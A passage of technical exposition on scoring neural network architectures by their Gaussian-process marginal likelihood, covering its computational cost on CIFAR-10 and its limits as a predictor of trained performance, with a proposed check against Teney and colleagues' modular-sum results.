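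The marginal likelihood takes much more computation. Estimating it by drawing random networks is impractical for more than a few dozen examples. The formula avoids this sampling, but the matrix K has 2.5 billion entries for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and the computation needed for its determinant grows with the cube of the number of images. For a convolutional network, each entry is itself slow to calculate. Mellor and colleagues mention a related shortcut from Park and colleagues (2020), who used many random networks to approximate the Gaussian process, fitted it to the training data and used its validation accuracy as the score.

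A high marginal likelihood also doesn't guarantee a good trained network. It describes guess-and-check, and the infinite-width formula leaves out feature learning, so it should underestimate how well networks do on tasks such as staircase functions. It also doesn't show which of two rules the designer intended. On the coloured digits, an architecture that favours the colour rule could have a high P(S) because that rule fits the training labels. The modular sums would be a fairer test because their training and test data follow the same rule. One could estimate P(S) for each activation and multiplier before training, then check whether the highest values match the settings that Teney and colleagues had to train every network to find.
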